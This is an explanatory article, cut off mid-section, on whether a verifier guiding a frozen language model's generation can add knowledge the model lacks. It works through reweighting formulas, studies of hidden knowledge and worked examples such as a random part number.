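# Whether verifier-guided generation can add knowledge a base language model lacks

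## Generators, verifiers and the dispute about what verification adds

Verifier-guided generation is a family of methods for improving a language model's output without retraining the model. A second system, called the verifier, scores, filters or comments on what the model writes, and its judgements determine the final output. The methods are especially suited to mathematics and programming, because checking an answer there is often easier than finding one.

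Researchers disagree about what the verifier contributes. Some think it can only help the model produce text it could already have written, while others think a verifier that contains facts the model lacks can get those facts into the output. The answer matters to people who hope to make a general model useful in a specialist field by pairing it with a small verifier that has knowledge of that field, and to people who have to judge what a model could be made to do.

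### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the prompt and any text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In sampling, one token is drawn at random according to those probabilities and added to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 70 per cent and "Sydney" 25 per cent, so it would wrongly answer "Sydney" in about a quarter of runs.

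The text written so far is the prefix. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to produce text from a trained model, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it. Each factor depends on every earlier token, so an early error changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

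*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same process as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and together they fully determine the next state. The number of possible texts of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. That is too many to list and score, so practical methods have to work from samples.

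A system can also use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each position instead of sampling one at random. This gives the same answer every time, so a verifier has no other answers to compare it with.

The generator is the language model whose text the verifier judges. The dispute concerns a frozen generator, whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay fixed whatever the verifier reports. A frozen generator can still produce different text when its input changes.

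### Kinds of verifier

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns a score given a problem, the reasoning written in response and, optionally, further context such as a reference answer or an external knowledge base. Much of the dispute depends on this optional context, because it can give the verifier information about the question that the generator lacks.

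Many verifiers are trained models. Developers collect answers marked right or wrong and train a model to predict the mark. Such a verifier can be smaller than the generator. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), scoring models with 8 to 72 billion parameters helped choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Other verifiers are ordinary programs. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives as examples proof checkers and unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its results with expected ones. A set of unit tests contains the expected results for a task, whereas a proof checker contains rules of logic but nothing about how to prove a given theorem. A verifier may also check text against documents. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from scores, lists structured knowledge bases and Wikipedia among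 the sources of such judgements.

Wu's list also includes the generator judging its own output. If it does so with the same weights and no extra context, any improvement has to come from what those weights already hold.

Verifiers also differ in when they can score an answer. An outcome verifier scores only finished answers, while a process verifier scores partial ones, after each step of reasoning or even each token. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an idealised process verifier as one that accepts a prefix if and only if some continuation of it would satisfy the requirement. This is a demanding standard, because the verifier must in effect determine whether a good ending exists before it has been written.

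Trained process verifiers fall short of this ideal, and not all are designed to meet it. Liu and colleagues distinguish between verifiers that estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer and verifiers that judge whether the step itself is correct. The two kinds can score the same step differently, because a logically sound step may not bring the answer any closer.

### Four uses of a verifier

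The simplest way to use a verifier is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete answers and the one the verifier scores highest is returned. Rejection sampling instead draws complete answers until the verifier accepts one. In both methods, the generator gets no feedback from the verifier and starts each answer from the same prompt. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that more samples raise the chance that a correct answer is among the candidates but do not ensure that the selector picks it. Good candidates and a good selector are both necessary.

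A useful baseline is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers and uses no verifier. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts the methods it compares into those without a verifier, those that apply the verifier's scores to completed answers, and those that use the verifier to direct the search as answers are generated.

Verifiers that check partial answers can direct the search. In a simple version described by Botta and colleagues, the generator proposes one token at a time, and the process verifier accepts or rejects the resulting prefix. After a rejection, the generator keeps proposing tokens until the verifier accepts one. Beam search keeps several prefixes, extends each, and drops those with the lowest scores. Some versions can also backtrack by erasing the last few tokens when the text reaches a dead end. In all of these methods, the verifier can catch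 a mistake before it ruins the rest of the answer.

A system can also adjust the token probabilities themselves. Wu describes a method, RAD, that combines the generator's probability for each candidate token with a score for that token, and samples from the result. The scores may come from a verifier or from a small guiding language model. Welleck and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the small model's. Adjusting probabilities overlaps with checking partial answers, since rejecting a token outright amounts to setting its probability to zero. In practice, adjustment usually requires access to the generator's probabilities, while a system can reject tokens or steps using only samples.

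Written comments differ because they change the generator's input, although its weights are still frozen. The verifier produces text, such as "the second step divides by zero", the system adds it to the prompt, and the generator writes a revised answer.

Welleck and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. A compiler can report that the code has an error, where it is and what type it is. Best-of-N can use this information only to choose between candidates, while a generator that reads the error message can use it to revise the code.

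### The two positions

The first position holds that a verifier merely reweights what the generator already offers. Every candidate is the generator's own; the verifier makes some candidates likelier to survive and others less so. Much of the field's language fits this picture. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes its task as "extracting" a high-quality response from a pre-trained model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, take as their target the generator's own distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the verifier, so that an answer with probability zero stays at zero. (They also speak of "eliciting new reasoning capabilities", a phrase with a foot in each camp.)

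Botta and colleagues define the task so that an output counts as a solution only if the generator gives it a probability above zero. An algorithm that ignored the generator and wrote its own valid string could therefore still fail. This stipulation is sensible for their purposes, but it is not evidence about what verifiers can do.

People usually support this side with evidence from training, not from frozen generators. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many solutions to a problem, an automatic checker marks them right or wrong, and a weight update makes the right ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained this way with their base models on mathematics. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. *Curriculum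 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this happens because training has nothing to reinforce on a problem when none of the sampled solutions is correct.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models question by question, on tasks that included factual questions, mathematics and code. On a hard graph-colouring task, a trained model was right 96 per cent of the time with one attempt per question, and its base model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. Across the full set of 3,404 questions, another version of the trained model solved 48 that the base model never solved within the sampling budget, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Training seems mostly to have reweighted answers the base model could already produce, though the 48 questions may be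 exceptions.

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single dataset in two ways. Training it to imitate written solutions maintained or increased the number of questions it could solve on all six benchmarks, while training it with rewards for correct answers reduced that number on four of them. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model, but it suggests that the limit may lie in how little information a right-or-wrong mark provides. Verifiers can also give more detailed feedback.

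These results also may not carry over to a verifier paired with a frozen generator. During training, the model is graded on practice problems, and it then answers new questions on its own. With a frozen generator, the verifier grades answers to the question being asked, and it may contain the answer itself.

The second position is that if the verifier has facts of its own and its judgements shape the output, those facts can end up in the output. Welleck and colleagues argue that models outside the generator can add information the generator does not contain, so a system with a verifier may have capabilities the generator lacks. They suggest this could be because the verifier had additional supervision or because evaluating is easier than generating. Only additional supervision favours the second position, because if the whole gain comes from evaluation being easier, the output need not contain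 any new facts.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) makes the claim more strongly, arguing that a high-quality verifier "can inject reliable external knowledge" and that a biased one will draw the model away from the truth. It again studies retraining, here in repeated rounds on data filtered by the verifier, and in its theory the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge. It leaves the behaviour of verifiers in large language models to later work, so the claim is only suggestive for frozen generators.

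The two sides disagree more about what counts as added knowledge than about how the systems work. One side asks whether the generator could have written the answer, while the other asks where the information came from to identify that answer as the right one among all those the generator could have written.

Elicitation means getting a generator to output knowledge that its own weights hold, while injection means adding information about the answer that only the verifier had. A single correct answer can involve some of each. Suppose a generator asked for the capital of Australia sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney, and a verifier with an atlas picks Canberra. Most of the information came from the generator, which narrowed the world's cities down to two, and the rest came from the atlas. A low success rate doesn't prove that the generator lacked the fact, because a model's weights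 can hold facts that seldom appear in its outputs.

### The part-number example

The verifier's contribution is easier to identify in a case without such a mixture. A manufacturer registers a new valve under the part number 4827, which it drew at random, so nothing about the valve or older parts hints at the number. The number appears in a single document, where the verifier can look it up. That document was never in the generator's training data or prompt.

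The generator does have the form of the answer right, in that it always replies with four digits. It writes one digit per token and at each place gives all ten digits the same probability, one in ten. By the product rule, each of the 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999 then has a probability of one in 10,000. (A real model would probably lean towards familiar strings such as 1234; equal odds keep the arithmetic clean.)

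The bit is the natural unit for the information the generator is missing. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities, so the generator is missing $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, the number of halvings needed to get from 10,000 possibilities to one.

The generator could already produce 4827, as someone who holds the first position can point out, but it was equally likely to produce any of the 9,999 wrong numbers. If a system built from this generator and this verifier reliably gives 4827, then 13.3 bits of information must have passed from the document to the output. The four uses of a verifier convey that information differently: as a choice among finished answers, a series of acceptances and rejections, a change in the probability of each digit, or a sentence that states the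 number.

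## What it means for a language model to lack a fact

The generator in the part-number example lacks the number. Most real failures are harder to classify. A model that gives a wrong answer might give the right one on the next run, or the right answer might be recoverable from its internal computations even though the model never writes it. These cases need separate names because a verifier has to supply far more information in some than in others.

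### Four grades of lacking

A fact is *unreliable* in a generator when the right answer appears among its samples, but not often enough to count on. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might usually answer Canberra but sometimes Sydney. The verifier only has to tell the right candidate from a few wrong ones. It may not need outside information, since a majority vote would pick Canberra here.

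A fact is *out of reach* when the generator almost never produces it in any practical number of samples, even though its weights narrow the set of possible answers. Suppose a model has learned that an obscure novelist married a French painter, but not which painter. If the right name has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ samples is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 samples give a chance of about one in a thousand. A verifier that only checks finished answers will therefore almost never have a right one to accept. To help, it has to intervene during generation or add information to the prompt, and it has to have information that identifies the painter.

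A fact is *hidden* when the generator almost never writes the right answer, yet its internal states can be used to rank that answer above every wrong one. (Internal states are the lists of numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, to turn the prompt into token probabilities.) The verifier needs access to these states, but no information of its own about the fact. It also needs another source of candidate answers, because the generator almost never proposes the right one. A list of every possible answer would be enough, even if the correct one isn't marked.

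A fact is *absent* when nothing in the model distinguishes the right answer from wrong answers of the same kind. The valve's number is absent, so all the information that identifies it has to come from the verifier.

Sampling alone can't sort facts into these grades. When a question has only two possible answers, a model that lacks the fact can still guess right half the time, so the fact looks unreliable rather than absent. Even 4827 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 samples. Conversely, an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3 per cent, but not necessarily zero. Separating hidden facts from absent ones requires examining the model's internals or asking the question differently.

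### Facts that a model ranks first and never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a study from March of that year, took the look inside. They define knowledge by ranking. Take a question with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any function that uses the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to $S$, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

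$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Random scores give a $K$ of about one half, and perfect knowledge gives 1.

The same formula can measure external or internal knowledge. The external measure scores an answer using only the model's token probabilities, either how likely the model is to write the answer or how likely it is to reply "correct" when shown the answer and asked to judge it. The internal measure may also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

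One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine has the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The pool had two correct answers and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, giving a $K$ of 0.375, while a classifier that used the model's internal states ranked all eight correctly.

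The study tested three small open models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its roughly 1,700 questions were about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers picked these relations because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they drew 1,000 samples plus the greedy answer, and a larger model marked each one against the answer in a database. On 64 per cent of questions the model never produced the database answer, so the researchers added it to the sampled answers by hand.

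The linear classifier multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge for every model on every relation. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

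On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9 per cent of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the pool. A stricter count of these hidden facts, which also requires the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, leaves 7.2 per cent. Subtracting the 9 per cent from the 56 per cent leaves about 47 per cent of the questions, on which the fact was inaccessible or absent.

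Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier as a verifier to choose the best of the 1,000 samples. This raised the share of questions answered correctly from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent, a relative gain of 12 per cent. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, the classifier would have reached 32.0 per cent. Selecting among the model's own samples cannot achieve this further relative gain of 40 per cent.

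A perfect selector choosing only from the answers the model wrote would have scored 44.3 per cent. So on about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a right answer that the classifier could not pick out. The researchers suggest that some of these right answers were guesses. A verifier with a catalogue of buses or a marriage register could identify them, but it would be adding information by doing so.

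### Whether the classifier supplies the knowledge

The classifier is a trained verifier, so a sceptic could argue that the "hidden" facts came from the classifier and were never in the generator.

The classifier is unlikely to have memorised the test answers. The researchers removed test questions from the training set. For marriages, they also ensured that no one who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other, since knowing that A married B also reveals whom B married. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well, which would be odd if the classifier were storing facts.

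The classifier could still have learned general regularities, such as which record labels are common, or that a manufacturer's name often shares a word with its product's. This may explain the Volvo case, where both correct answers contain a word from the question. A classifier that favors such answers would score perfectly there even if the model contained no information about buses.

The classifier could have learned a different shortcut, which is to favor probable answers. The correct answers in its training pairs were the model's own greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. But this shortcut would have worked against the finding, because it would rank an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples near the bottom.

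In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put factual questions to eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Where a model failed, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the first token of the right answer over up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions about the same relation. A trained classifier ranked the right token above all the decoys in 27 to 31 per cent of failures. As a control, the same classifier trained on random labels did so in 10 to 15 per cent, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys.

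Random labels can't teach a classifier which answers are common, so this control doesn't rule out learned regularities. The same study also used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to a middle layer, as if the computation ended there. This method involves no training, so it can't add knowledge of its own, yet it still ranked the right token above the decoys in 23 to 42 per cent of failures.

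The methods often disagreed about which facts were readable, though, and only 10 to 16 per cent of failures passed all three methods that Ruscio and Thompson tried. It seems fairly certain that models hold some right answers they don't write, but whether a particular fact appears hidden or absent can depend on the method. Their test also covers only the first token, which may begin several different names.

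Two other studies raise doubts about what such classifiers detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored information, and that false answers based on a strong association are produced through nearly the same internal steps as true ones. If so, a high score could mean that an answer is familiar, whether or not it is true.

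Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers using a different model's states often did about as well. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and on factual questions a model's own states gave an advantage, of about 5 per cent, only where the models' results differed. On mathematics, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage.

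The familiarity worry applies to *Inside-Out* more directly than the second result does. The classifiers in Ashuach and colleagues' study see only the question, so they can succeed by detecting hard questions. Difficulty can't help rank several answers to one question, because it is the same for all of them. Familiarity can differ between answers, so it probably accounts for some of the 9 per cent, though nobody has measured how much. To account for all of it, familiarity would also have to explain the untrained logit lens result.

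### Newer and larger models

The three models in *Inside-Out* were small when the study appeared and are now well behind the frontier. Ruscio and Thompson repeated their tests on models from the more recent Qwen3 family, up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't read the internal states of the largest commercial models, so their tests have to rely on prompts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as storing a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. It counts as knowing the fact only if it also correctly answers four questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. Each test requires a majority of correct answers over eight responses.

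GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they had to answer without reasoning first, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning switched on, the failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent. (There is a limit to this remedy: Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found that making the reasoning longer still did not consistently help.)

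These failures differ from the hidden facts of *Inside-Out*. Eight responses are too few to show that a model would never write the answer in 1,000 responses, and a model that fails only on the reversed questions already counts as not knowing the fact. The study does suggest a milder form of hidden knowledge, in which the model readily states a fact when the prompt resembles the text where it learned it. If so, a verifier could get the model to state such a fact by supplying context, without access to internal states or knowledge of the answer.

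How many facts a model lacks depends heavily on its size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model failed to store fell from 85 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent with 27 billion. A verifier that improves a small model's answers about public facts may well be supplying facts the model never stored. When the same verifier improves a frontier model's answers, it is more likely helping the model recall facts it already stored, even on obscure topics. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled only 63 per cent of the obscure ones, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones.

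Wikipedia is a favourable source for such a test because developers almost certainly train models on it. A manufacturer's unpublished parts list would give very different figures.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Some facts appear to be missing only because of how researchers mark the model's answers. Exact string matching marks "PSG" wrong if the answer key has "Paris Saint-Germain". *Inside-Out* used a model to mark answers because exact matching would have missed between 60 and 81 per cent of the correct ones, depending on the relation.

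*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the generator's output rather than changing how answers are marked. For each question, the method fetches a list of candidate names from a knowledge base, with one approved spelling for each. At every step, the generator can choose only a token that continues a name on the list. The generator's weights and prompt don't change.

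On 19,137 general-knowledge questions, this raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3 to 46.0 per cent, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 20.8 to 33.0 per cent. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that standard tests underestimate what models know.

Besides fixing spelling, the list narrows the possible answers. It contains only names that the knowledge base uses as answers to that kind of question, so the list for a question about a language contains only languages. To measure the effect of this narrowing, the researchers allowed any of 3.6 million names instead. The larger model then scored 35.8 per cent and the smaller one 29.1. As a rough estimate, approved wording accounts for about a quarter of the larger model's gain and two-thirds of the smaller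 one's, and the shorter list accounts for the rest.

In the previous section's terms, the list is a simple process verifier that rejects any token leading away from a listed name. It contains information about which answers are possible, but not about which one is correct for the question. This can help the generator produce a fact that is hidden or unreliable. It would not help with the valve, because a list of all four-digit numbers would not make the generator any more likely to give the right one.

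### Arbitrary facts and derivable conclusions

The grades describe a model's relation to an answer, but the kind of answer also matters. Zhao and colleagues use "arbitrary fact" to mean a fact that cannot be inferred from general patterns, such as a person's birthday. The valve's number is another example. If a model has never encountered an arbitrary fact, no amount of reasoning will produce it except by luck, and the information that identifies the right answer must come from outside the model.

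A conclusion is derivable if it follows from what the model already has. For example, any model that can do long division can derive that 4827 is 3 times 1609. The generator might still fail to find the factors in thousands of attempts, for lack of computation. A verifier that multiplies the proposed factors and compares the product with 4827 can help greatly without holding any fact about the number that the generator lacks. Much of the evidence that verifiers only reweight comes from mathematics and code, where most answers are derivable, so it is weak evidence about facts that are not, such as part numbers.

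Many questions can be only partly answered from general patterns. One question in El Hamdani and colleagues' set asks for the language of *Choti Sarrdaarni*, an Indian television series. The title contains a Sikh honorific, so a model that has never read about the series can infer that the language is probably Punjabi. Unconstrained decoding gave that answer, while constrained decoding correctly answered Hindi. General patterns narrow thousands of languages down to a few, but the title does not reveal which one the producers chose.

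If a model gave Hindi and Punjabi a probability of one half each, a verifier that identified the right answer would add one bit. If the model gave Punjabi a much higher probability, the verifier would have to add more, because it would have to correct a reasonable but wrong inference.

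## The argument that a verifier can only reweight

People who think a verifier cannot add knowledge to a generator's output often rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full. It has four steps:

1. When a verifier's scores guide a frozen generator, the system aims to give each answer a probability proportional to the generator's own probability for it times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The reward is the verifier's score, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how much the score counts.
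2. Multiplying cannot raise a zero.
3. So every output lies in the generator's *support*, the set of outputs to which the generator gives a probability above zero.
4. The generator already knows whatever lies in its support.

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly mathematics and hold for many real systems. Step 4, a claim about what it means to know something, is much weaker.

### Where the formula comes from

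Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the generator's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. The task is to choose a new distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that earns more reward. If average reward were all that mattered, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, because the model then stops producing varied text. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the generator:

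$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ penalizes departures from the generator more heavily.

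To find the best $q$, write $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the two terms:

$$J(q) = \beta \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The numerators don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This gives a proper distribution:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it back gives $J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $q = q^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for sequences of states.

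Korbak and colleagues mainly discussed retraining, but Rohatgi and colleagues state the same objective for a frozen generator and a single prompt. The system must then sample from $q^*$ without changing any weights. Other methods work one token at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a rule that adds a multiple of the reward to the logarithm of each candidate token's probability, which again multiplies the probability by an exponential of the reward.

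Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and a generator can give only three answers when asked when it opened. The verifier gives a reward of 2 for the right year, 1 for a year off by one, and 0 for anything else.

| Answer | Generator's probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1930 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 1931 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

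At $\beta = 1$, the weight for 1930 is $0.10 \times e \approx 0.27$ and the weight for 1913 stays at 0.90. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77. At $\beta = 0.25$, the factor for 1930 rises to $e^4 \approx 55$, so 1930, the near miss, becomes the most likely answer. The factor for the correct year is $e^8$, or almost 3,000, but its probability stays at zero because the base model gave it zero probability.

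The KL penalty guarantees this result because the divergence is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an answer that $p$ rules out. Systems that only choose among samples can't return an answer the generator never writes, so they face the same limit. These include best-of-N and other searches for the highest reward, even when they don't aim at $q^*$.

If the generator gives 1931, the correct year, a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the formula raises that probability to 99.98 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether generators really assign zero probability to correct answers.

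### Real zeros and their source

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since $e$ to any finite power is above zero, every token gets some probability. Every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore gets some probability too, as Wu and colleagues note. For a model sampled this way, step 3 is true but doesn't exclude any of these texts.

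In that case, "only reweighting" isn't a restriction either. Let $t(y \mid x)$ be any distribution over the possible answers, from any source. If the verifier's reward is $\beta \log \left[ t(y \mid x) / p(y \mid x) \right]$, the formula multiplies $p$ by $t/p$ and returns exactly $t$. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related fact to steer a large language model. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities given by the tuned and untuned versions of a smaller model. A reward can therefore contain everything that distinguishes one language model from another. In the part-number example, a verifier that multiplies the weight of 4827 by about 990,000 raises its probability from one in 10,000 to 99 per cent.

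Many systems do give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, though. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95 per cent. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) gives the rule for combining a reward with such a cut-off. A token inside the kept set gets the generator's score plus a multiple of the reward, and any other token gets a score of minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero however high the reward would have been. The cut-off also saves computing time in the RAD method, which has to run its reward model separately for each candidate token.

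With a top-k of five, the part-number generator would keep five of the ten digits at each place, leaving 625 of the 10,000 numbers. If 4, 8, 2 or 7 is dropped from its place, the generator can't produce 4827, whatever the reward. The support argument is strong for a system like this. But an operator can raise $k$ from five to ten without changing the weights, which would make the other 9,375 part numbers possible to generate without teaching the generator any of them.

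### Comments change the distribution

The formula multiplies $p(y \mid x)$ while the prompt $x$ stays fixed. If the verifier writes a comment $c$ and the system adds it to the prompt, the generator samples its next answer from a different distribution, $p(y \mid x, c)$. Suppose the comment is "the register lists this valve as 4827". A generator that can copy from its prompt will now write 4827 almost every time, although no reward has multiplied that answer's probability. The comment can even restore an answer whose probability top-k sampling had set to zero, because it makes 4 the most probable first digit.

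The number in $c$ came from the verifier, even though $p(y \mid x, c)$ is still the generator's own distribution, as a defender of the argument could point out. Step 1 therefore covers only verifiers that score outputs. Revision loops in which the verifier writes text for the generator to condition on need separate treatment.

### A typist who knows nothing

Step 4 fails even for verifiers that only give scores. Imagine a typist who hits keys at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, with every key equally likely each time. The probability that 36 keystrokes produce the sentence "canberra is the capital of australia" is $27^{-36}$, or about one in $3 \times 10^{51}$. Every other true sentence that can be typed on this keyboard also has a probability above zero. The typist doesn't need to know any of these facts to type this way, so being in the support is not enough for knowledge.

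The typist would also "know" that Canberra is the capital of Indonesia. This sentence also has 36 characters, so it has the same probability. To know a fact, a system must at least treat the right answer differently from wrong ones, and the typist doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues use the same idea when they define knowledge by ranking.

If a verifier with an atlas rejects every page that doesn't correctly state Australia's capital, the typist will eventually produce a page that passes, after an absurdly long wait. All the information about which city is the capital comes from the atlas, even though the typist supplies the keystrokes.

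Korbak and colleagues' reading of the formula supports the same conclusion. They treat it as Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The generator's distribution is the prior, or the belief before the evidence arrives, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence. Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero, but it can still be informative. A detective with ten suspects learns something when a fingerprint matches one of them, even though the culprit was already on the list.

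### Support at a realistic budget

The best reply is that "support" should mean the answers a generator can reach with a realistic number of samples, which is closer to what many researchers have in mind. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) says that sampling-based methods are fundamentally limited by the base model's ability to produce good candidates. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning, that it concentrates a model's output on "high-likelihood" lines of reasoning that were already there.

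Wu and colleagues give a precise version of this argument. They call a question accessible to a model if a single sampled response passes verification with probability above a threshold $\epsilon$.

This version correctly excludes the typist, but it gives odd results for the part number. The chance of seeing 4827 at least once is about 1 per cent with 100 samples and 86 per cent with 20,000. Drawing more samples could therefore move the number from outside the generator's support to inside it without adding any knowledge to the generator.

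Redefining support in this way replaces a yes-or-no claim about what a verifier can do with a claim about how much work it takes. The new claim is sound. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) includes a proof about a problem with a single hidden right answer. Each sample finds the answer only with the probability that the model gives it, and asking the verifier about a guess helps only if the guess happens to be right. If the generator gives the right answer a probability of $p$, plain sampling needs about $1/p$ attempts on average. (Methods that check partial answers can be much cheaper, because what matters for them is coverage at each step and not over the whole answer.)

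However, the number of attempts needed to sample an answer does not by itself show where the knowledge came from. A generator might find the prime factors of a large number only once in 10,000 attempts, as rarely as it produces the part number, but a verifier needs only the question to check them.

### An information test for injection

The factoring case and the valve differ in information, so information is a better basis for a test than support. Injection has occurred when the output carries information about the answer beyond what the generator and the prompt carry. Let $A$ be the right answer, $G$ the generator's weights, $X$ the prompt and $Y$ the system's output. Then injection has occurred if

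$$I(A; Y \mid G, X) = H(A \mid G, X) - H(A \mid G, X, Y) > 0$$

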